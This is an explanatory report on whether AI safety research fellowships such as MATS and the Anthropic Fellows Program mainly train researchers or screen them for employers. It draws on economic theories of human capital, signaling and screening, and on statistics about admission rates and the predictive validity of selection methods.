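# Do AI Safety Research Fellowships Train Researchers or Screen Them for Employers?

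## What the fellowships do and what is disputed

An AI safety research fellowship is a paid or supported program in which a junior researcher spends a few months on a project under a mentor. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including both technical research and policy work. Fellowships seem to have become the default way for researchers to enter this small, young field, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of about three years of published material on AI safety hiring.

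Many alumni of the best-known programs now hold jobs in AI safety. But these programs reject the great majority of applicants, and the people they accept would probably do well even without a three-month program. It is therefore unclear how much the programs contribute to their alumni's success, and their funders have good reason to want to know.

### One fellow's path through MATS

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is an independent nonprofit that runs one of the largest fellowships. Applicants to its January 2027 cohort who want to run experiments on AI models must fill in a general form, write two answers of 200 to 600 words, name two referees and take a 20-minute reasoning test by September 6, 2026. Those who advance take one or two standardized assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three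 to five hours. They can then apply to as many "streams" as they like, each of which is one mentor or a few mentors with a shared research agenda.

Through October the mentors read these applications, interview some applicants and set work tests, such as coding or writing a research proposal. Mentors rank the applicants they would like to work with, and applicants rank the streams. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, a matching procedure then turns the two sets of rankings into a single offer. Applying takes a lot of unpaid work. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one unsuccessful applicant to an earlier cohort reports spending 22 hours on it, 13 of them on questions from particular streams.

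MATS decides which applicants the mentors see, and the mentors choose fellows from that group. MATS (2026) scored applicants centrally for the first time for the Summer 2026 cohort, then passed about 600 of them to the streams, which had previously reviewed their own applicants. Many of the mentors work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Redwood Research, where fellows may later look for jobs. Staff at some potential employers therefore help choose the fellows before the program has taught them anything.

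The main phase runs for twelve weeks, full time, in Berkeley or London. Each fellow receives $1,600 a week and $24,000 worth of computing, along with housing, travel and weekday meals. Fellows can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who tracks the project and helps when it stalls. They usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end.

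How much teaching this involves depends heavily on the stream, as the descriptions in MATS's *Autumn 2026* show. At the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that does mathematical work on neural networks, two or three hours a week with the mentor is not uncommon. One biosecurity mentor offers two half-hour meetings a week for strategic direction and warns applicants that he will not debug code. In the stream that Anthropic's researchers run, mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows have about a week to try them before stating their preferences.

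After the twelve-week main phase, fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. According to *Applying to MATS*, acceptance depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of what the fellow produced in the main phase. About 80 percent of fellows who apply are accepted, and about three quarters of all fellows continue. The extension makes up roughly 60 percent of the total time fellows spend in MATS, so an estimate of what the program teaches would leave out more than half of that time if it covered only the first twelve weeks. Admission to the extension is also a second round of selection, based on three months of work rather than an application form.

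By the time a fellow looks for a job, she may have a paper and a mentor who has watched her work for up to fifteen months. Fellows from the Anthropic stream often go on to Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. MATS reports that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

The employers who hire these alumni pay little of the cost in cash. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025. About 96 percent came from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Good Ventures, a foundation closely tied to it. AI companies have given computing credits, worth an estimated $100,000 from Google in 2025 and $120,000 from OpenAI in March 2026. Their larger contribution is the time their researchers spend mentoring. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow at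 $40,800 when raising money for the 2026 programs.

### Other kinds of fellowship

Some employers run their own fellowships. The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. Anthropic researchers pitch project ideas, much as they do in their MATS stream, and fellows choose among them. The stipend for the 2026 cohorts was $3,850 a week, more than twice what MATS pays, though MATS also provides housing. Constellation, which runs the fellows' Berkeley workspace, manages applications and interviews.

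Anthropic openly links the program to hiring. Its notice for those cohorts listed interest in a full-time role among the marks of a good applicant and said that strong performance may indicate that a fellow would fit in at the company, though it guaranteed no offers. More than 35 percent of past fellows have since joined Anthropic. The program has also expanded beyond safety research. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, a university careers notice for January 2027, lists tracks in machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning. OpenAI started a pilot fellowship in September 2026 that runs until February 2027.

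Mentees in SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, work remotely for three months, typically for 5 to 20 hours a week, so students and employees can take part while keeping up their studies or jobs. The announcement *SPAR Spring 2026* listed more than 130 projects and required no earlier research experience. Mentors review the applications here too.

Policy fellowships are the fourth type. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gives early-career people and established professionals three months for a research project, and its *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* gives the purpose as deeper knowledge and new connections. The Horizon Fellowship in Washington places people in government offices and think tanks, which makes it closer to a job placement than to a supervised project. Policy fellows are not always junior. *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, from the Institute for AI Policy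 and Strategy (IAPS), lists a senior fellow with more than two decades in national security and technology policy, including a senior civilian post in the US Army. A fellowship may well be useful to someone with her experience, but it would hardly serve as basic training.

### How many fellows there are

The usual estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Zurek gives this range without a calculation. It seems to come from a count that program organizers published in April 2026, which covered around twenty research fellowships but had no breakdown by program. It is also unclear how much policy work the range covers. Zurek cites it under technical research and separately guesses that governance and policy programs produce fellows in the "mid-hundreds" each year, while the organizers appear to have counted both kinds together.

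The estimated total probably includes SPAR and other part-time programs. MATS made about 120 offers for the summer of 2026, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced a move to three cohorts a year, which would come to about 360 fellows. Anthropic's program adds perhaps 120 a year at its average pace. That leaves at least 1,500 people for all the other programs, a number that seems hard to reach without part-time ones. If so, the estimate counts a mentee who gave a project five hours a week and a MATS fellow who stayed for fifteen months as one fellow each. This ambiguity about who counts as a fellow also lets two programs claim to be the largest. Kidd says MATS is, and SPAR's organizers said their spring round was.

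The range is good enough to show that fellowships have become a large part of a small field. It gives little indication of how much training the field receives, and findings about MATS may not apply to the typical fellow. Zurek warns that much of the public information on talent in AI safety comes from Kidd and MATS.

### Five things a fellowship may do for a fellow

A fellowship may make the fellow a better researcher through time with a mentor, advice from a research manager and the experience of taking one project from idea to paper.

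A fellowship can also certify its participants to employers. An employer who knows how few applicants get in, or who trusts the mentor's recommendation, learns something about a candidate that her CV does not show. SPAR's organizers openly advertise this benefit, calling the work that mentees and mentors produce a "strong signal for future opportunities", and Zurek lists proof of commitment to the field's mission among the things entrants gain.

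Fellowships also introduce fellows to other people in the field. MATS urges fellows to come in person because daily contact with the cohort and with others in the field is a core part of the program. A fellow may hear about a job or meet a future co-founder this way without becoming any better at research.

Separately, a stipend and a computing budget let someone work full time on a problem she would otherwise have worked on in the evenings or dropped. A fellowship can also speed up a career that was already heading the same way. If a fellow would have reached the same job eighteen months later by another route, the program has given the field eighteen months of her work, which may be worth a lot but is much less than a whole career.

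In practice these benefits come together. Writing a published paper, for example, gives a fellow practice in research and shows employers that she can do it. Two imaginary cases show the difference between teaching and certification. Suppose a fellow could never tell anyone that she had taken part, and her name was left off the paper. Whatever she had learned would still help her, but the fellowship would be worthless as a credential. Now suppose an applicant was accepted but spent the three months at home. She would have learned nothing from the program, but an employer who trusts its admissions process would still have reason to interview her.

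### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether fellowships work may be asking what causes alumni to succeed, what employers see in a fellowship, or how fellowships benefit the field.

Alumni success can be divided into a selection effect, the part that comes from who was admitted, and a treatment effect, the part that the program caused. The treatment effect includes the credential, the contacts and the money as well as the teaching. The complaint that a fellowship is "just screening", or sorting people by ability, can therefore mean two things. One is that alumni would have found the same jobs without the program, so it changed nothing for them. The other is that the program made them no better at research but brought them to the attention of employers who would never have noticed them otherwise, which may have changed their whole careers.

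A hiring manager may treat a fellowship purely as a filter even if the fellows learned a great deal there, because an employer does not need to know why a candidate is good. Zurek reports that John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that the shortage of experienced researchers makes organizations extremely selective, so they look for people who can contribute without much supervision. A fellow who can work this way is equally attractive to them whether she learned to do so during the program or before it.

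Whether the field gains from a fellowship depends on the program's counterfactual value, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If the runner-up for an alumna's job would have done it nearly as well, the field gained little from her getting it, however much the fellowship helped her.

A fellowship can help the field through screening alone. For example, twenty junior researchers might compete for four jobs. Four of them would do good work, but employers cannot tell which four from their applications. If employers pick at random, they hire 0.8 good researchers on average. If a fellowship first takes all twenty, teaches them nothing, watches them work for three months and correctly reports which four are good, employers hire those four. The field gains 3.2 more good researchers on average than it would from random hiring.

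In a different case, four outside candidates who are already known to be good researchers are ready to take the four jobs. This time the fellowship turns all twenty of its fellows into good researchers. Four of them win the jobs, and the four outsiders do something else. Every fellow's skills improved, but the field still has four good researchers in four jobs. It gains only if the fellows are better than the people they displaced, if someone creates more jobs, or if the other sixteen fellows find useful work elsewhere.

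## Human capital, signaling and screening in economics

Economists have long debated a similar question about schools and colleges. Graduates earn more than people who left school early, and the gap could come from what they learned or from how able they already were. Gary Becker treated training as an investment that makes people more productive. Michael Spence, Kenneth Arrow and Joseph Stiglitz later showed that education could raise graduates' pay even if it taught them nothing.

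### Who pays for training

Becker (1964), in *Investment in Human Capital*, began with the costs of training. A trainee produces less while she is learning, and others spend time and materials teaching her. The earnings she gives up are a cost of her training, just as fees are.

Who pays for training depends on where the skill is useful. General training makes a worker more productive at many firms. A doctor trained at one hospital, for example, can work at any other. A firm that paid for such training could not recover the money by underpaying her afterwards, because a competitor would offer her more. In a competitive market the trainee therefore pays, usually by accepting a lower wage while she trains. If she could produce $2,000 worth of work a week and her training costs $800 a week, the firm will pay her $1,200. Specific training is useful only at the firm that gives it. Each side loses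 what it invested if the other ends the job, so Becker expected them to share the cost.

Most of what a fellow might learn about research is general, since she could use it at any AI company or nonprofit. Becker's argument implies that employers will pay little for such training, which fits MATS's reliance on donors. Fellows also pay a share, in lost earnings, if they could earn more elsewhere. Becker described the US military as being in a similar position to those donors, since it paid for much of its recruits' training and then lost many of them to civilian employers. Well over 90 percent of American commercial airline pilots had learned much of their trade in the military. The military wanted to keep the people it trained, but a donor who wants more AI safety researchers has less reason to care which organization hires them.

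Human capital includes more than technical knowledge. Econlib's blog post *What Arrow Said* (2012) quotes Arrow's remark that punctuality and getting along with others also count, if people acquire them at school. A fellow who learns to work for a week without supervision has gained human capital even if she has learned no new mathematics.

### Spence's signaling example

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered employers who cannot tell how productive an applicant is when they hire her, so they have to guess from the characteristics they can see. She cannot change some of these, such as her age, but she can acquire others, which Spence called signals, by spending money, time or effort.

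In Spence's example, Group I workers each produce 1 and Group II workers each produce 2. An amount of education *y* costs a Group I worker *y* and a Group II worker *y*/2, counting time and effort as well as money. Education doesn't change what either produces.

Suppose employers believe that everyone with at least *y\** of education belongs to Group II and everyone else belongs to Group I. They pay 2 to people who reach *y\** and 1 to people who do not. Stopping short of *y\** or going past it earns nothing extra, so each worker chooses either no education or exactly *y\**.

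- A Group I worker earns 1 without education and 2 − *y\** with it. She does without if 1 > 2 − *y\**, which means that *y\** is greater than 1.
- A Group II worker earns 1 without education and 2 − *y\**/2 with it. She acquires it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, which means that *y\** is less than 2.

Any *y\** between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. Employers find that their beliefs were right, and no worker can do better by changing her choice. But a higher requirement within this range raises Group II's education costs without sorting people any better. The results below assume that half of all workers belong to each group.

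| | No signaling | *y\** = 1.2 | *y\** = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group I worker's income after education costs | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Group II worker's income after education costs | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Average output per worker | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average education cost per worker | 0 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

Without signaling, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5, which both groups would prefer. Yet when the education requirement is 1.2, a Group II worker ends up with 1.4 if she meets it and 1 if she skips education. Meeting it costs her 0.6 and raises her pay by 1, a private gain of 0.4. Total output does not rise, so society loses the 0.6.

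Group II can benefit from signaling if its members are rare. If one worker in five belongs to it, the average wage without signaling is 1.2. An education requirement of 1.2 leaves each Group II worker with 1.4 after education costs, but the wage of Group I workers falls to 1 and average income after education costs falls to 1.08.

Spence also showed that an education requirement can persist even if it gives employers no information about applicants. In the earlier case of two equal groups, suppose employers assume that anyone with less than 0.4 of education belongs to Group I, and pay everyone else the average wage of 1.5. Group I workers then get the education too, because 1.5 − 0.4 is more than the wage of 1 they would otherwise receive. The credential no longer distinguishes anyone because everyone has it, but a worker without it would be paid less. Fellowships could end up like this if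 they became so common that employers expected every junior applicant to have done one.

### Arrow's filter

Arrow's *Higher Education as a Filter* also appeared in 1973. In his model, the college sorts students, and employers learn about them from its decisions. He assumed that college improved neither students' knowledge nor their habits. As Econlib points out, he did not believe this of real colleges. He thought professional schools and undergraduate science courses taught real skills, and he chose a one-sided model to develop the filtering idea clearly.

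Arrow's college filters students twice, when it admits them and when it decides who graduates. Burdett (1976), in *The Testing and Sorting Functions of Higher Education*, asked whether employers learn anything new from the second filter. In Burdett's example, three equal-sized groups of school leavers have school records of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Each record is both the student's chance of graduating and the average productivity of people with that record. If the college admits the top two groups, average productivity is 0.5 among all school leavers, 0.55 among entrants and about 0.555 among graduates (correcting small slips in Burdett's arithmetic).

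Graduates look slightly better than entrants, but only because more of them come from the 0.6 group. Within that group, graduates are no more productive than dropouts. An employer who could see the school records would learn nothing from the degree. Burdett called this sorting and reserved "testing" for a process that creates new information. As an example of testing, suppose that half of the 0.6 group can produce 0.7 and the other half 0.5, and that only the more productive half can pass the final exam. Graduates from the group then average 0.7, which no one could have known from their records.

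Fellowships both sort and test people. A program that selects applicants on their degrees and published papers is mostly sorting them by information that employers could collect themselves. It can also create new information by setting a new coding test or having a mentor watch a fellow work for three months. The review for the MATS extension is also this kind of testing.

Sorting can still save employers money. Burdett noted that one institution may be able to collect records more cheaply than many employers could, or may be the only one that knows how well those records predict performance. A program that scores thousands of applications and later sees how its fellows do might have both advantages.

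### When sorting raises output

In Spence's example, sorting changes what people are paid but not how much they produce. Stiglitz (1975), in *The Theory of "Screening," Education, and the Distribution of Income*, showed that sorting can raise output when people are suited to different jobs. If a typist would make a better plumber and a plumber would make a better typist, they can produce more of both by switching.

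He also showed that workers may buy too little screening. Suppose half of all workers are specialists, who produce 2.8 in a skilled job but only 1 in an unskilled one. The other half are generalists, who produce 2 in an unskilled job and nothing in a skilled one. (The numbers are invented to fit his conditions.) If employers cannot tell them apart, they put everyone in unskilled jobs and pay each worker the average output, 1.5.

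Suppose a specialist can pay 1.5 to prove that she is one. She would then earn 2.8 and keep 1.3, which is less than the 1.5 she already gets, so she does not do it. But if every specialist did, specialists would keep 1.3 each, generalists would earn 2, and average income would rise to 1.65. Screening would therefore benefit society even though no specialist gains by paying for it herself. A subsidy solves this problem. If a tax of 0.35 on everyone funds 0.7 of each specialist's screening, both kinds of worker end up with 1.65.

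Employers will not necessarily screen workers themselves. Stiglitz argued that a firm profits from discovering a good worker only while it can keep the discovery secret. Once other firms know, they bid up her wage and she gets the benefit. Becker had similarly argued that learning about an employee's talents pays a firm only if competitors cannot learn the same thing.

Donors may have a reason to fund fellowships even if fellows learn nothing in them. A small nonprofit would not spend three months testing a researcher whom a larger company could then hire, but a donor who cares about the whole field might pay for the test. This argument holds only if the screening changes who does which job. A company that runs its own fellowship benefits in a different way, because its staff know how good a fellow is before competitors do.

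Stiglitz also doubted that an institution could easily separate screening from teaching. Teachers learn about their students by working with them, and a school has to teach students something before it can test them on it.

### How a fellowship differs from Spence's education

Spence's workers pay for their education, while a MATS fellow receives $19,200 in stipends over twelve weeks. A student with no other income would want the stipend whether or not she was good at research. Her willingness to attend is therefore weak evidence of her ability, and the program has to choose among applicants. Stiglitz anticipated this case, writing that if nobody could fail, everyone would try to enter the best school and admissions committees would have to do the screening. A fellowship is much closer to Arrow's college, which also selects its students, than to Spence's education.

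Applicants still bear two costs that could act as signals, the work of applying and the months they give up.

Applying can satisfy Spence's condition that a signal must be easier to obtain for more productive people, even if everyone spends the same time on each application. Suppose each application takes 22 hours, as it did for the MATS applicant mentioned earlier, and a strong candidate has a one-in-five chance of an offer each time while a weak one has a one-in-fifty chance. The strong candidate needs 110 hours of applications per offer on average, and the weak one needs 1,100. This gap comes entirely from the program's ability to tell them apart. If it chose at random, both would need the same number of hours on average, and employers could not learn anything about a candidate's productivity from an offer.

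Lost income works differently as a signal. A software engineer with a salary of $200,000 loses about $46,000 over twelve weeks, far more than her stipend replaces, while a student may lose nothing. If better engineers have better-paid jobs, this cost rises with ability, whereas Spence's model needs it to fall. An employer could still take the sacrifice as evidence that the engineer cares about AI safety. Spence allowed that the same signal may be informative for one type of job and useless for another.

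His warning about wasted effort applies mainly to the applications. If twenty people each spent 22 hours competing for one place, the total would be 440 hours, or eleven full working weeks, almost as long as the main phase of MATS. The real total is probably lower, because programs reject many applicants before the longest tasks. Some of the effort also produces useful information or practice. But lengthening an application without changing who is selected is equivalent to raising *y\** from 1.2 to 1.8.

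### What each theory predicts

The theories make different predictions about people who were admitted but never attended, about applicants rejected just below the cutoff (near misses), and about what happens once an employer has seen someone's work.

| | The program builds skill | Joining is a costly signal | The program screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted but never attended | Gains nothing | Gains little, as she did not give up the months | Gains most of the benefit if admission carries the information, and less if mentors' observations do |
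| Near miss compared with someone barely admitted | Does worse research and has worse job prospects | Does equally good research but has less to show employers | Does equally good research but looks weaker to employers |
| After employers see the work | The fellow's advantage lasts | The advantage fades | The advantage fades |

Another possibility is that fellowships neither teach fellows anything nor give employers information about them. Applicants who narrowly missed admission would then do as well in every respect as those who were barely admitted, and alumni would succeed only because fellowships select people who would have succeeded anyway.

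A gap in job offers between the two groups would rule out that possibility, but it could come from training or from the credential. Suppose a program scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more. Those admitted average 80 and those rejected average 40. Applicants with 69 and 70 are nearly identical, but an employer who sees only the program's decision will treat the 70 as an 80 and the 69 as a 40. The credential could therefore produce a large gap at the cutoff without any training. To detect training, someone would have to compare the quality of later research by applicants just above and just below the cutoff, preferably without knowing who had been a fellow.

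If a program screens fellows while they take part, it should also help some and may hurt others. A fellow who impresses her mentor gets a strong reference, but one who disappoints may be worse off than if she had never taken part, because employers will wonder why her mentor has so little to say. These gains and losses could partly cancel out, leaving a small average effect even if the program changed many careers. A program that mainly teaches should leave few fellows worse off.

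### What happens when employers see the work

Employers rely on credentials when they hire because they have little else to go on, but after a year they know more about the worker. Altonji and Pierret (1997) based a test on this in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2001. If employers first judge workers on visible traits such as years of education, and then learn how productive they are, pay should come to depend less on education and more on traits that employers could not see at first.

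A long-running survey of young Americans recorded their wages and a measure of such a trait, their scores on an aptitude test called the Armed Forces Qualification Test. Employers would not usually know these scores. As the young men in the sample gained experience, their test scores became more important for their wages and their education became less so. This pattern fits employers who first judge workers by their credentials and later revise their opinions.

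The faster employers learn how productive workers are, the less a signal can be worth. Altonji and Pierret (1996), in *Employer Learning and the Signaling Value of Education*, estimated the speed of this learning from the same survey. They concluded that signaling could explain only a limited part of the return to education, even if employers learned fairly slowly, because schooling is expensive and a signal that raises wages only until employers learn a worker's productivity cannot recoup that expense. Their conclusion depends on strong additional assumptions.

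That reasoning is weaker for fellowships, which last months and pay a stipend. If a credential gets someone a research job a year earlier, it was easily worth twelve weeks of her time, even if her employer ignores it after hiring her.

Employers may also take longer to learn how good a worker is in research. Arrow argued that in a complex production process, employers cannot tell what each person contributes, however long they employ her. It is similarly hard to tell what each person contributed to a safety paper with eight authors, and a manager may wait a year or more to find out whether a project was a good idea. But a manager who reads a researcher's code every week may know a great deal about her within a month.

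Employers also learn only about the people they hire. Spence noted that an employer's false beliefs about a group can persist if they keep that group out of the market, because the employer never sees evidence to the contrary. A lab that interviewed only former fellows would learn nothing about applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship. Those applicants could then remain at a disadvantage for years even if they were just as skilled as the fellows.

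A lasting advantage for fellows over non-fellows is weak evidence that the fellowship trained them. A fellow whose credential got her a first job will have learned from that job, and two years later she may be a better researcher than a non-fellow. The fellowship would have caused that difference by getting her the job, even if it taught her little.

### Two tests of a credential on its own

Economists estimate what a credential is worth by comparing people with the same skills who differ only in whether they hold it. Two well-known studies of American school credentials made this comparison and reached different results.

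Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000), in *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*, studied an exam that people who left high school early can take to earn an equivalent certificate. Each state set its own passing standard, so some scores earned a certificate in one state but not in another. The researchers compared the later earnings of young dropouts with the same scores in stricter and more lenient states. They adjusted for other wage differences between states by using the earnings of people who had scored high enough to pass in either kind of state. The certificate raised the earnings of young white dropouts near the cutoff by 10 to 19 percent, but they found no statistically significant effect for dropouts from minority groups.

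Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, studied students in Texas and Florida who had to pass exams to receive a diploma. They used a regression discontinuity design, comparing students who barely passed on their last chance before the end of high school with students who barely failed. The two groups had almost the same scores and had spent the same time in school, but those who passed were much more likely to get a diploma. Clark and Martorell allowed for the fact that some who failed got a diploma later, and found little evidence that the diploma itself raised earnings.

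One likely reason for the difference is that employers could learn more about some candidates than others. A GED certificate may be the only sign that a candidate has more academic ability than other dropouts. A student who barely failed her exit exam had still stayed to the end of high school. An employer could learn that from her application, so the missing diploma might have added little information.

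The GED estimate depends on the assumption that lenient and strict states would otherwise have shown the same wage pattern across scores. Clark and Martorell compared students under the same state rules, so their result depends less on such an assumption and deserves somewhat more weight as a measurement, although it concerns a different credential. Neither study measured what students had learned in school, because the people compared had about the same skills whether or not they held the certificate.

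The same comparison would be harder to interpret for a fellowship. An applicant who barely gets into MATS receives mentoring, money and contacts as well as a credential, while a student who barely passes an exit exam receives only a diploma. A near-miss study of MATS would therefore estimate the combined effect of these benefits. Both school studies also measured earnings in large labor markets where few jobs required research skills. In AI safety, the credential may matter most for getting an interview.

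The two results still suggest which fellows would benefit most from having the fellowship's name on their CV. An employer already has good evidence about an applicant who has published several papers or just done well in the employer's own work test, so she is in a similar position to the student who finished high school without a diploma. A self-taught programmer from a university the hiring manager has never heard of is closer to the GED candidate, and being able to say that MATS accepted her could make a real difference.

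## Admission rates, work tests and how well they pick

Most AI safety fellowships reject well over 90 percent of applicants, but how much of their success comes from selecting good people rather than training them depends mainly on how accurately they choose. A program that admitted 3 percent of its applicants at random would be just as hard to get into as one that chose carefully, but its fellows would be no better than the average applicant. Admission rates are also a poor guide to how exceptional the fellows are.

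### How few applicants get in

The most detailed figures come from an analysis of MATS's admissions, dated May 2026, on a website that names no author or publisher. Someone at MATS or working for MATS probably wrote it, because it draws on private application records and mentors' ratings and calls MATS's scoring formula "our composite". The technical notes to one part, *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* (2026), mention what seems to be an instruction file for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which suggests that an AI assistant helped.

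The written summaries sometimes contradict the tables, which are safer to rely on. The same part gives the top tenth of applicants a 60 to 70 percent chance that a mentor will rank them. That is impossible if the figure for the top fifth was 29 percent, as its table shows.

In the summer 2026 round, 2,203 people applied to MATS and 126 (5.7 percent) received offers (MATS, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2026). Pivotal, a nine-week research fellowship in London with about 25 fellows at a time, typically accepts around 3 percent of applicants and estimates that similar programs accept 1 to 5 percent (Pivotal, 2026). Zurek writes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent, though she had not yet published the research behind this claim.

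These rates count applications, and one person can send several. Suppose 1,000 people all apply to the same five programs, which have 30 places each. Each program admits 3 percent of its applicants, but if nobody takes more than one place, 150 people, or 15 percent of the applicants, become fellows.

Applying to several programs is fairly easy because the questions overlap. The applicant who spent 22 hours on MATS recommends working hard on its general form, since most of the answers can go straight into other applications (*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*). Some people also complete several programs. *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026), from the ERA research fellowship, lists someone who had been a fellow at both LASR and MATS. If every successful person in the example took two places, only 7.5 percent of the 1,000 would become fellows.

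About 26 percent of applicants to MATS's summer 2026 program had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026). If each application had an independent 5.7 percent chance of success, someone who applied three times would have a 16 percent chance of at least one offer.

In practice the attempts are not independent, and returning applicants do much better than first-timers. Mentors ranked 15.2 percent of returning applicants and 6.2 percent of first-timers. MATS plays down this gap because it narrows among those who reach the final stage, but even there the rates were 25.9 percent and 14.6 percent. Returning applicants may have become better researchers or learned how to fill in the form, and weaker applicants may not have reapplied. MATS asked only whether people had applied before, so it cannot separate these explanations.

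A fellowship can have a low admission rate and still have unfilled places. Zurek reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, presumably because too few applicants meet a fixed standard. Such a program's admission rate depends on how many unsuitable people apply. If 60 of 2,000 applicants meet the standard, it admits 3 percent. If an advertising campaign then brings in another 2,000 applicants who don't meet it, the program admits the same 60 people and its rate falls to 1.5 percent.

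Programs do try to attract more applicants. Pivotal pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a successful candidate, and it has shortened its main application form so that most people can finish it in under an hour. It also published a calculator, *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, to help people decide whether applying is worth their time.

Completed applications to MATS rose from 1,296 in one cohort to 2,210 in the next, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026). Offers rose only slightly, so the admission rate fell from roughly 9 percent to under 6 percent. MATS redesigned its application between the two rounds, so the counts may not be strictly comparable.

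### What selection alone could achieve

Psychologists measure the accuracy of a selection score by its validity, the correlation between the score and later performance. Validity typically ranges from 0, where the score is useless for predicting performance, to 1, where it predicts performance perfectly.

Suppose MATS gave every applicant a score with a validity of 0.5 and admitted the top 5.7 percent. If the scores follow a bell curve, the people admitted would score, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the average applicant. (About one applicant in six scores more than one standard deviation above average.) With a validity of 0.5, half of this lead carries over into performance, so the fellows would perform 1.0 standard deviations better than the average applicant before the program had taught them anything.

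Now suppose that the best 15 percent of applicants would find AI safety jobs without a fellowship. This percentage is invented to show how strong the effect of selection can be. About 48 percent of the fellows would then find such jobs even if the program did nothing for them, more than three times the share among all applicants.

| Validity of the score | Fellows who would find safety jobs anyway, if the program admits 5.7 percent | The same, if it admits 3 percent |
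|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 15% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 54% |
| 0.7 | 68% | 77% |

With a validity of 0.5, cutting the admission rate from 5.7 to 3 percent makes the average fellow only 0.13 standard deviations better. Raising the validity from 0.50 to 0.57 would have the same effect without rejecting more applicants. A program that admits 6 percent with a good test can easily end up with stronger fellows than one that admits 3 percent with a poor test.

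This arithmetic also gives a rough check on whether selection alone could explain how many MATS alumni work in the field. MATS reports that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni do. With a validity of 0.5 and the current admission rate, selection alone could produce that figure only if about a third of all applicants, or about 750 in a round of 2,203, would have found such jobs without MATS. With a validity of 0.7, the required share would be about a fifth, or a little over 400 applicants.

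Either number seems high for such a small field, so MATS probably helps its fellows' careers, though the benefit could come from the credential or the contacts as easily as from the teaching. This is only a rough check, because earlier cohorts had smaller applicant pools and different admission rates.

A score with a validity of 0.5 also misses most of the best applicants. If MATS used one to choose 126 fellows from 2,203 applicants, it would admit only about 32 of the 126 who would have performed best. This supports Zurek's worry that fellowships lose many of the most promising candidates for quite random reasons. It also means many narrowly rejected applicants are as able as many fellows, which makes them a useful comparison group.

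### How well employers' tests predict performance

A validity of 0.5 is close to what employers get when they combine several hiring methods. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed decades of research on how well such methods predict job performance. The follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), lists the resulting estimates beside the ones most people had relied on since 1998.

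| Hiring method | Validity, 1998 estimate | Validity, revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (every candidate gets the same questions) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Combinations of one to five common methods had an average validity of 0.47. In a particular workplace, a method can do much better or worse than its average. Structured interviews had the highest average validity, but it varied a lot and was below 0.18 in about one setting in ten.

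Some of the estimates changed because newer data had become available. Others changed because earlier researchers had mishandled range restriction, which is the shrinking of a correlation when everyone in the sample has a similar score. Range restriction also makes the MATS data hard to interpret. If MATS admitted the top 5.7 percent of applicants purely on a score that had a correlation of 0.5 with performance across all applicants, the correlation among its fellows would be only about 0.21. Someone who looked only at the fellows would greatly underestimate how well the score predicts performance.

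More than half a century ago, the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge a selection exam by how well it ranks the people it selected, according to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*.

Researchers try to correct for range restriction by estimating what the correlation would have been among all applicants. Sackett and colleagues found that many had overcorrected. If an employer hires the top half of candidates on a test, the scores of those hired are 60 percent as spread out as the scores of all candidates. But about 80 percent of the studies tested existing employees who had been hired some other way. Their scores would usually be at least 90 percent as spread out as those of applicants, so these studies needed little or no correction.

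Psychologists still disagree about how large the correction should be. The proposals in *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a review of admissions tests for health professions, range from no correction to more than 70 percent. Corrections matter most for highly selective programs, such as a fellowship that takes one applicant in twenty.

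The follow-up by Sackett and colleagues also notes that work tests and job knowledge tests are generally unsuitable for entry-level jobs in which people learn the necessary skills after they start, because the tests measure what a candidate can already do. A fellowship that relies heavily on work tests will tend to choose people who need less training. Practice also raises scores on these tests more readily than scores on measures of general intelligence or personality, so a rejected applicant may be able to improve her result before trying again.

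### How MATS scored its applicants

MATS's selection for summer 2026 had three stages. In the first, applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model rejected those who clearly fell short, and 1,991 of the 2,203 passed. In the second, a language model scored their materials against written criteria, and 804 advanced. (MATS also gives a rounder figure of 600, which seems to cover only people who wanted to run experiments.) In the third, mentors considered 519 of the 804 more closely, mostly through work tests and interviews, and ranked 189. Of these, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

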